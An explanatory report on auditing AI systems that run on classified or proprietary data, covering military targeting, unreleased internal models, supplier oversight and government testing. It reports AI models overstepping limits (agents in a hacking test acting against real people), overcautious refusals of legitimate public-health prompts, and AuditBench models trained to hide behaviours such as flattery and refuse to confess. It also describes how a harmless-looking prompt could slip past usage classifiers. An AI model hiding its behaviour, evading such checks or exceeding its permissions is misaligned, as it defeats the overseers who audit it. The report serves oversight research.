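# Auditing AI systems that run on secret data outsiders cannot inspect

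## What secrecy keeps from an auditor

An AI audit independently checks an AI system, or claims about it, against stated criteria and produces a finding that others can rely on. Investors rely on audits of company accounts without seeing the books, much as shoppers rely on food inspections without seeing the factory. AI auditing is young, and outsiders are not allowed to inspect some of the systems whose mistakes would do the most harm. A military may run a model on classified information, which a government restricts by law to people with a clearance and a need to know. An AI company may keep its newest model secret, along with everything its staff have learned about it.

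An audit starts from a claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that is supposed to stay accurate on noisy pictures. The auditor adds a specified amount of noise to the test images and measures whether the accuracy holds. Besides test results, the evidence can include logs, data, monitoring records and documents that developers wrote during their work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. Auditors also need to look beyond the test score because it means little if the tested model is not the one in use.

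### Two examples

In Example A, a military command uses a large language model to help pick targets. The command has licensed the model from a commercial supplier and runs it on a network for secret material, with no internet connection. The model receives descriptions of objects that other software has detected in drone footage, summaries of intercepted calls and reports on earlier strikes. It returns a ranked list of possible targets with a short justification for each. An analyst reviews the list, and an officer decides what to strike. An auditor would want to know how often a civilian building has appeared near the top of the list, how often the analysts caught it, and how long they spent checking.

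The case is invented, but it closely resembles real systems. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes Defense Department software that searches thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and, ultimately, potential targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Anthropic's language model Claude was already in use on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven toolkit when the department agreed in May 2026 to put eight other companies' AI on such networks.

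Example B, also invented, is an unreleased model inside an AI company. The company finished training it two months ago and has not announced it. A few hundred engineers use it every day to write code and run experiments, with fewer safeguards than a customer would get. Internal tests suggest it is far better at finding flaws in software than anything the company sells. An auditor would want the model, those test results, and the record of who approved staff use. Brundage and colleagues expect that developers might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use, or offer versions with fewer guardrails only to selected customers. If so, testing public products would reveal little about the systems of most concern.

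The two situations can overlap. Breaking Defense also reported that the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, was using Anthropic's Mythos model before the public could use it.

### Four kinds of secret

**The data going in.** In Example A, the inputs could reveal where the drones fly and whose calls the military can hear. The command has good reason to shut out everyone without clearance, including most of the supplier's engineers, because an enemy who knew what the sensors pick up would avoid them. In Example B, the inputs are training data and the prompts that staff type. The company keeps them from rivals, and privacy law may restrict who can see any personal records they contain. Insiders can be shut out too. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book on the subject, relays the point that government lawyers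 will struggle to trace the data behind a national security model, especially when a private contractor trained it.

**The weights** are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Suppliers guard them from customers as well as competitors. An organization that deploys someone else's model typically holds the logs and prompts but neither the weights nor the training data, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). The command in Example A may therefore depend on a model whose weights its own specialists cannot inspect. This secrecy has a safety rationale as well as a commercial one, since a thief could strip out the model's safeguards. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues for giving outside evaluators much deeper access, but it also lists model theft,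 manipulation and leaks among the risks of doing so remotely, and includes nation-states among the likely attackers.

**The use.** Governments may classify military operations, including the fact that a model was used in them, so an overseer does not know what to ask about. Patel notes that legislators may be unaware that analysts produced a key intelligence report with AI tools, or that an autonomous system contributed to civilian harm. Even a list of systems may be incomplete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for the US Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the Defense Department's baseline inventory of AI activities left out the classified ones; officials said later phases would deal with the gap. In Example B, the company keeps its use secret for commercial reasons, because rivals could infer its plans from what its engineers do with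 the model. Of the four kinds, this one is the easiest to overlook, because nobody requests an audit of a system they have never heard of.

**The results and failures.** A record of failures can show attackers what to exploit. An adversary who learned that the model in Example A overlooks launchers parked under bridges would park them there. In Example B, the sensitive file might list the prompts that defeated the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already withhold details of how they think someone could misuse their models for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But the same file may embarrass its owner, so legitimate and illegitimate motives for secrecy are hardest to separate here.

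### Clearances, air gaps and Impact Levels

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs US classification and sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To see classified material, a person needs a security clearance (a favorable ruling on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular information. The agency could therefore withhold the strike records in Example A even from an auditor with a Top Secret clearance if it decided the auditor didn't need them.

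Officials can restrict access further through special access programs, which they reserve for exceptionally vulnerable or threatened information. The Information Security Oversight Office supervises the classification system, but an agency head may let only the office's director and one other employee into such a program or, for the most sensitive programs, only the director.

Some of the order's provisions affect what an auditor could publish. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new, so a table of harmless-looking errors could become secret. But agencies must, whenever practicable, put a small classified portion in a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate. The order also forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. It encourages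 challenges to wrong markings, but only from people already authorized to hold the information, and an outsider would first have to learn that the document exists.

An air gap adds a physical barrier to the legal one by keeping a network disconnected from outside networks. Suppliers now sell products for this setting. Palmer (2025), a vice president at Google's public-sector business, announced that an air-gapped appliance had been authorized for secret Defense Department data. To test such a system, an auditor has to go to it or rely on someone who can.

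Google's authorization was for Impact Level 6. The Defense Department uses Impact Levels to decide which cloud services may hold which data. The *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency, defines them. Level 2 covers material that could be made public, Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified material, and Level 6 covers information up to Secret. A Level 6 service must run on infrastructure separate from the provider's other clouds, and users reach it through SIPRNet (the department's network for Secret communications) or other approved circuits.

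The guide's definitions end at Level 6, and for anything above Secret it refers readers to cloud services that the intelligence agencies offer. Breaking Defense calls Level 7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". The War Department, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, nonetheless used the term in its announcement of the May agreements.

At either level, the assessors judge whether a cloud is secure enough to hold the department's information, and an official on the customer's side then accepts the remaining risk. Neither level measures how well an AI model running inside that cloud ranks targets.

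### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

Companies, which cannot classify information, protect it through trade-secret law and contracts. Trade-secret law generally covers information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under a confidentiality agreement, an outsider sees the material and promises not to pass it on. Brundage and colleagues describe ways to strengthen these agreements: liability for breaches, monitored laptops, work on company premises, and "clean teams" whose members stay out of decisions in which the information would give them a conflict of interest. Even with these measures, export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing some material, and an auditor who serves several AI companies could carry ideas from one to another.

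A company can choose to waive its trade secrets, but an official who shows classified files to an uncleared auditor risks prosecution, so Example B is in principle easier to open than Example A. In practice, the company's discretion also works against the auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Sometimes the evaluator's name is also undisclosed.

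### What each kind of access can miss

Auditors who get past these barriers may still receive different kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and the intermediate calculations that lead to an answer. What some researchers call outside-the-box access covers code, training data, internal test results and interviews with staff.

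"Grey-box" access has two meanings, and a company that promises it could deliver either. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for a partial view of the internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it for the logs, prompts and settings of a deployed system without any internals.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and trained them not to confess when asked. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

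The investigator found the hidden behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as raw text outside the usual chat format. This requires only query access, but of a more permissive kind than a chat window offers. The gains came mostly from models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions. They largely disappeared for models that had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession.

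Access to internals helped less than its advocates might expect. Tlaie and Farrell liken black-box testing to biology without a microscope. Here, five tools that read or altered the models' intermediate calculations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of easier targets and made almost no difference on another. One of the tools, which pushed the target toward honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often neglected a tool, failed to separate signal from noise, or could not turn good evidence into a hypothesis, so internals may still be useful to a more capable investigator. The results suggest that handing over the weights achieves little unless the auditor has the skill and time to use them.

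The experiment did not include access to documents or staff, but its design shows that documents would probably have helped. The researchers had planted each behavior by training on either 40,000 fictional documents describing it or 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. An auditor who could open those training files would probably have identified the behavior in an afternoon. But documents reveal only what somebody wrote down and chose to hand over. If a behavior had arisen by accident, no file would describe it, and an auditor could find it only by examining the model itself.

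In Example B, queries might show how well the model finds software flaws but not that a second, stronger model exists. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. An audit at the lowest level relies largely on queries and company statements, and they list undisclosed systems among the things it cannot detect. In Example A, a tester could run invented scenarios through the model for weeks without learning that analysts approve its suggestions in ten seconds, because that information would be in the logs and the analysts' memories.

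### The double black box

Deeks has given the best-known account of how these difficulties combine. She argues that national security decisions already happen inside one black box because classification hides them from the public. Citizens depend on surrogates such as Congress and the courts to check these decisions for them, but Congress has few staff and limited expertise, and courts largely defer to the executive. AI adds a second black box inside the first, because users and even programmers generally cannot tell why a system made a given recommendation. As a result, overseers see less, and officials do not fully understand the decisions they make.

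Deeks is concerned that secrecy breeds sloppiness and groupthink even among honest officials, and that AI makes it harder for overseers to tell whether an action was lawful, whether the advice behind it was good, and who is to blame when it goes wrong. Her remedies include reports to Congress modeled on those for covert action. Patel raises a practical difficulty with that idea, which is that such reporting assumes separate, identifiable events, while a battlefield system may run continuously in the background. Somebody would have to define which of its countless outputs warrant a notification.

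Deeks's picture of an inner and an outer box also seems to fit companies. The inner box is the same, since developers too have limited insight into how their models work, and the outer box of secrecy looks similar to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues give the same warning about groupthink. They also warn that safety staff may have to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a release date, a commercial pressure that Deeks's officials do not face.

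The metaphor fits less well in other respects. Deeks measures governments against duties of legality, accountability and public justification, and a private firm does not owe the public all of these. Governments also have overseers with a legal right to enter, even if those overseers are overstretched, while a company may have none unless a law or contract provides for one. The public can at least query a product that is on sale, but it cannot query the model in Example B, so the metaphor suits unreleased models much better than released ones.

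In Example A, two parties control what an auditor can see. The supplier controls the inner box, because it trained the model and guards the weights, and the military controls the outer one. Neither can see the whole, and an auditor needs both to cooperate. In Example B a single company holds both boxes, so it alone decides whether an auditor can look inside. According to Patel, Deeks writes that technology companies "exacerbate" the problem, since they might misstate how reliable their systems are or refuse to share data and algorithms with the government, though she also counts them among the possible checks on it.

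### Three questions for every method

A description of what an auditor can see has to name the kinds of information kept secret as well as the kind of access. For example, a tester may have the complete weights and know nothing about how anyone uses the model.

An audited party can control its auditor without making threats. It can choose the auditor, set the fee, scope and schedule, decide who needs to know, or let the auditor hope to be invited back next year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor whose pay does not depend on the result may still believe that getting future work depends on it.

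Most people affected by a secret system will read only a summary of the audit, if that. The public version of the 2022 GAO report, a mild example, omits whatever the Defense Department, the body under review, deemed sensitive. Readers cannot check the missing pages, but they can trust the report because of what they know about GAO's legal standing and habits. A newly founded testing firm has no such history and would have to give readers some other reason to trust it.

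## What the supplier can see after a model enters a classified network

In Example A, the supplier is the outsider who understands the model best, because it trained the model and knows how it tends to fail. AI companies often forbid certain uses, so the supplier may also want to monitor whether customers comply. Its ability to do so depends largely on who runs the model. In 2026, a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, and the department's agreement with OpenAI, made two different arrangements public.

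A forbidden request shows how they differ. One night, the command in Example A is short of officers. An analyst tells the model to choose a target and send the coordinates directly to an armed drone, and no officer reviews the choice.

### When the supplier hands the model over

From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a family of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic delivered a finished model to the department or its main contractor. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with a federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic says that after delivery it cannot see how anyone uses the model and has "no back door or remote kill switch". The brief also describes the model as static, meaning that it does not change on its own. To alter its behavior, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the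 government would test before using it.

The brief is advocacy. The department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal term for a supplier that might sabotage or spy on government systems, so the company had a strong incentive to stress how little it could do. But the government largely stopped contesting this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a parallel case, records that nobody rebutted Anthropic's evidence about access. By then, government lawyers had written that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

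The one partial exception is that the department can let Anthropic engineers with clearances work on a deployed model. According to Anthropic, the department alone grants that access, for its own purposes and under its own supervision. An engineer might notice something odd, but only during a visit the department had arranged.

The district court also described a monitor in Claude Gov that records risk scores for prompts. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

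When the analyst in Example A types the forbidden request, the model may refuse, because its weights retain the effects of its training. Refusal is the only one of Anthropic's controls that could still block the request. If the model complies, the monitor might give the prompt a high score, but the score would stay on the military's network until someone with access looked at it. A colleague could object, and the commander could call off the strike. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits lethal autonomous warfare, but only as a contract term, and Anthropic would not learn of the request, so it could neither stop it nor report it.

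In June 2026, the technology news site The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. Given how Anthropic delivers its models, he would probably say this whether or not Claude was involved. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. He could know that from military policy, but not from watching anyone use the model.

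The company's reassurances have the same weakness. In its February *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, its limits had not affected a single government mission. Anthropic would probably have heard if officials had found the limits obstructive, but it had no way of knowing whether anyone had ignored them.

### When the supplier runs the model

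OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on February 28, 2026, the day after the government broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which military users send requests to a model and OpenAI runs the safeguards around it. These include classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests or answers, and OpenAI can update them. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the users, and the company promises that safety researchers with clearances will be "in the loop".

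OpenAI claims this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three red lines, which prohibit using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

Here the analyst's request passes through software that OpenAI controls. A classifier could flag the instruction to send coordinates to a drone and perhaps block the answer, though OpenAI did not explain which violations would lead to a block and which only to an alert. An OpenAI employee with a clearance could then investigate and raise the matter with the command or the officials who manage the contract. The employee could tell OpenAI's executives only if they also had clearances and the department agreed that they needed to know. OpenAI says its remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract, so its executives might have to decide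 whether to do that without knowing what the analyst had asked.

This is clearly better than seeing nothing, but a classifier reads text, and the text may look innocent. Suppose the command keeps its usual prompt and has a technician connect the ranked list to the drone's software, so that the drone attacks whatever ranks first. The request would be identical to the lawful one from the day before, and nothing in the answer would show that the officer was no longer involved. A request to track Americans would probably be easier to catch, because their names or phone numbers might appear in it.

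OpenAI replies that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its contract does not cover. This argument is persuasive for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but less so for one that receives its targets over a data link.

The contract is also narrower than the red lines. The clause OpenAI published forbids using its system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Department policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and she asked how officials decide what is appropriate. If they decided that the analyst's judgment was enough, the request in Example A might not breach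 the contract. OpenAI says the contract ties the department to today's laws and policies even if they later change, but that does not settle what level of human judgment today's policy requires.

OpenAI and the department strengthened the surveillance clause on March 2, and it now covers personal data that the government buys commercially. But it prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. To establish a breach, OpenAI would need to know what the user intended, and a classifier can provide only a guess based on the words.

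Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. His opinion is weak evidence because he was writing about a competitor that had just won the work his company was losing. OpenAI's own account is not much stronger, because it was a plan published at the start of the arrangement, with no record yet of what the classifiers had caught or missed.

### The Pentagon's case against supplier limits

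On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

The best argument for the department's position is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier may decline the military's business but should not join its systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

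The department also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call in real time to request an exception. Anthropic denies wanting a veto and says it offered contract language disclaiming one. Safeguards can also block legitimate requests, which could lead to deaths if it happened during a battle. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

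Michael went further in a four-page memorandum that the department used to justify the supply chain label. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government later relied instead on the possibility that Anthropic would "poison" a future version. The district court noted the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The government's only remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic.

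The fear of interference seems to apply much more to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's. OpenAI can update its classifiers while the military is using the model, whereas Anthropic could not change a model after delivering it. But the department accepted OpenAI's arrangement. A supplier that can block a forbidden request can also block a lawful one, by mistake or on purpose, and it is hard to see how any design could allow one without the other. Handing over the model avoids this risk because the supplier can no longer see the requests.

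### "Lawful operational use"

On May 1, 2026, the department announced the agreements to bring other companies' AI onto its classified networks. Warren lists eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven that day, without Oracle. The department said it would deploy the companies' technology for "lawful operational use".

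This standard makes it harder for a supplier to oversee how its model is used, even where the supplier can see the requests. Under Anthropic's terms, somebody checking the strike in Example A could look for a record that an officer had approved it. The new standard would require them to judge whether the strike was lawful, which depends on what the command knew about the building, how many civilians it expected to harm, and what its lawyers advised. A supplier would rarely see any of this, and the department's own lawyers would normally be the first to judge whether the strike was lawful.

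The department released almost no details of the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell which suppliers run their own models and which hand them over. The arrangements could vary widely. Martin describes Reflection as a startup that makes open-source AI. If the department runs an open model on its own machines, the developer may see no more than Anthropic did.

Warren asked for the full terms of all eight agreements by July 20, preferably in unclassified form. She also asked whether the terms differed between companies, whether OpenAI's contract still contained the language the company had published in February, and how the department checks AI-generated targeting information for accuracy. She noted that the department had cited only usage figures as evidence of success, namely more than 1.3 million employees and tens of millions of prompts in five months. She did not ask in any of her ten numbered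 questions what a supplier can see once its model is running. The answer would show whether the companies' promises about use are enforceable.

### Why the supplier is not an independent auditor

OpenAI's phrase "independently verify" is accurate in a limited sense, because the company would not have to rely entirely on what the department tells it. But this falls short of an audit, because OpenAI would be checking a paying customer under rules the two negotiated, and secrecy law would keep most of the results from everyone else. OpenAI would also be checking its own product. If the model in Example A had ranked a school as a military target, the supplier might be as reluctant as the command to disclose it.

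Anthropic's experience shows that a supplier takes a risk when it questions how its model is used. One grievance in Michael's memorandum was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. Michael later explained that an executive had commented on one operation to another software vendor. The district court found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the operation's legality or something else, and Anthropic took no steps to stop the use. Anthropic had no view of the network, so asking a business partner may have been one of the few ways it could find out anything.

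Other suppliers will have noticed how the department treated Anthropic. It canceled an agreement worth up to $200 million, and the company estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Hegseth had already told the company's representatives that he could choose from many vendors who had never raised such concerns.

Courts have so far ruled both ways on whether the government may do this. In August 2026 the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that asking "probing questions" does not turn a vendor into a potential adversary. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department over a separate designation under a different statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic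 PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Whitford (2026) reported that the dissenter, Judge Karen Henderson, had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department may keep Claude out of its systems.

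A complete victory for Anthropic would remove the label but would not make suppliers independent of the department. Both sides accept that the department may choose its vendors, so it could still replace one that asked too many questions. The supplier's most useful contribution to an audit may be the records its software creates. In Example A, Anthropic's engineers could explain to an auditor with a clearance how the monitor calculates its risk scores, even though they could not see the scores.

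## Testing and inspection by people with security clearances

A tester with a clearance and a need to know could read the risk scores that Anthropic's engineers never see. Governments already employ such people, some to test companies' models for dangerous abilities and others to check the weapons and software that the armed forces buy. The main US office for testing AI models had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published only a few. Britain's inspection of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, left a much fuller public record, although it concerned network software rather than AI.

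### How a cleared test works

Suppose the company in Example B lets the US government test its unreleased model for hacking ability and knowledge of biological weapons. The agency in charge assigns a biologist and two software security specialists, all with security clearances. Before granting a clearance, investigators look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and this can take months. US rules generally reserve clearances for citizens, so many capable AI researchers are ineligible.

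The test questions are classified, so nobody may type them into an ordinary commercial service, where they would end up in the company's logs. The simplest solution is for the company to copy the model's weights onto machines in a secure government room, where the testers leave their phones outside and the computers have no outside connection. The government then holds the company's most valuable file. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on an unpublished White House testing framework, reported that the government's precautions would include storing such models in high-security environments, limiting employees' access and keeping detailed logs of who used them.

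There are two reasons to keep the test questions secret. A well-chosen question about a pathogen can reveal which step in making a weapon is hard. Developers may also train on a question once it has circulated, deliberately or by accident, and a good score then means little. A biologist grades the answers, because a fluent but wrong answer could fool someone without training in biology.

The company supplies a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The ordinary version would refuse most of the questions, so the testers would learn how reliably it refuses but not what information it could give without safeguards. That information matters because a thief or a clever user might get past the safeguards. To judge the risk from the product as sold, the testers would need a second round of tests with the safeguards on.

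Running a model without safeguards can itself be dangerous. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how staff paused the riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered how they design tests. By October they could resume most of the work. Testing in a room with no internet connection would prevent most accidents of this kind, but it would make the tests less realistic, since real attackers have internet access.

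Afterwards the testers brief the company. They may say that the model broke into most of the test systems without saying which ones or how, because most of the company's engineers lack clearances. That could be enough for managers to delay a release, but it gives the engineers little help in fixing the problem. Officials then decide whether to tell the public anything.

The testers in Example B examined one copy of the model on one occasion. They did not see who approved its use by staff, and they could not be sure that the engineers were using the same version. Confirming that would take technical proof, which secure enclaves (hardware-protected parts of a computer) might provide.

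### What CAISI has tested and published

The US office that comes closest to this procedure is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows that its name has since changed again, but most coverage of its work uses the name CAISI.

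NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on May 5, 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI may test their models before and after release. CAISI had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that some of the more than 40 evaluations covered models that remained unreleased. A model like the one in Example B could have been among them without the public knowing.

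NIST wrote that the agreements also "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further, reporting that the models will be tested in such environments. NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations had involved classified questions.

CAISI's staff are measurement specialists who rely on other agencies for much of the secret knowledge. The agencies work together through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's founding members in November 2024: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May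 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They design tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises, in which they try to make a model cause harm. The subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. In Example B, the biologist in the secure room might well come from one of the national laboratories.

Very little of this work reaches the public. On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. According to Gizmodo's account of that report, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Later that month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He argued that open findings help other researchers and asked the two officials to let CAISI publish "to the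 extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

CAISI still published some assessments. NIST's list of its output includes later assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a joint assessment with the British institute of Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. The two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack. But in a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although studying them was one of its tasks under the administration's own AI Action Plan.

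Every model evaluation on NIST's list since the office became CAISI appears to concern a Chinese model. One innocent reason is that Chinese developers often release their weights, so CAISI can download and test their models without an agreement, whereas an American company that volunteers an unreleased model expects confidentiality. But confidentiality does not seem to explain the whole pattern. In late 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results once the models were out, apparently with the companies' cooperation. With the current selection, readers can see the faults found in Chinese models but cannot compare them with results for most American ones.

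### Classified benchmarks at the NSA

A week before the Wall Street Journal's report, President Trump had moved the most sensitive testing toward the intelligence agencies. His executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. NIST has only a consulting role.

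The White House completed the framework in August and told companies about it in private meetings. According to Axios, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either, and it excludes open models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

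It is also unclear how much testing has happened. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in late August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating or that companies had begun supplying models through it. "Access" could range from using a company's online service to running a copy of the model inside a government network. Only the second would let testers use classified questions without showing them to the company.

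The model in Example B might never enter this program, because the 30 days lead up to a planned release and the company has none planned. Officials also reportedly encouraged developers to bring models that were nearly ready for the public instead of early versions. A few hundred engineers could therefore use a powerful model for months before anyone in government tested it.

### A nuclear filter built from secret knowledge

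In most audits the company holds the secrets, but when the subject is nuclear weapons, the government does. It knows which details are dangerous, and the company is not allowed to know them. An AI company that wants to stop its model from helping someone build a bomb therefore cannot look up what to block.

Anthropic approached the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the US nuclear arsenal. By August 2025 they had worked together for more than a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). NNSA staff first red-teamed Claude in a secure environment. Anthropic, the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories then built a classifier to sort conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. It is meant to flag somebody seeking help with a weapon but not a student asking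 how a reactor works.

The NNSA compiled a list of warning signs, and Anthropic's engineers built the classifier around it without needing the secrets behind each item. They tested it on more than 300 invented prompts, which a company spokesperson told FedScoop protected the privacy of real users. The classifier was right 96% of the time in what Anthropic called preliminary testing. BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions and never flagged a harmless one.

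Those figures are encouraging but come from a small test. They are consistent with each other only if roughly three-quarters of the 300 or so prompts were dangerous, which leaves about 75 harmless ones. A classifier that flagged none of those 75 could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. Among real users, harmless questions about nuclear topics must vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a 1% rate could produce far more false alarms than correct alerts. Anthropic deployed the classifier on Claude's traffic and wrote that early data suggested it performed well there, but gave no figures.

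Neither outsiders nor Anthropic can check whether the list of warning signs is complete. If the NNSA left out a little-known route to a weapon because even a hint would reveal too much, the classifier might miss questions about it, and the test would probably miss them too if its prompts followed the same list. The collaboration is therefore better described as a safeguard than as an audit. It does show that cleared experts can give a company something more useful than a score, in this case a working filter. Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

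### Checking the government's own use

CAISI and the NSA ask what a model could do if someone misused it, but an auditor of Example A needs to know what happens when its intended users use it. The targeting model might have no information about nerve agents and pass every test of dangerous abilities while analysts approve its mistakes in ten seconds.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes a June 2026 government directive that requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems across the national security agencies, and describes this as a departure from earlier guidance. The listed aims include reliability and confidentiality. In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments deploy.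 Under that plan, the Pentagon would test systems that its own commands use.

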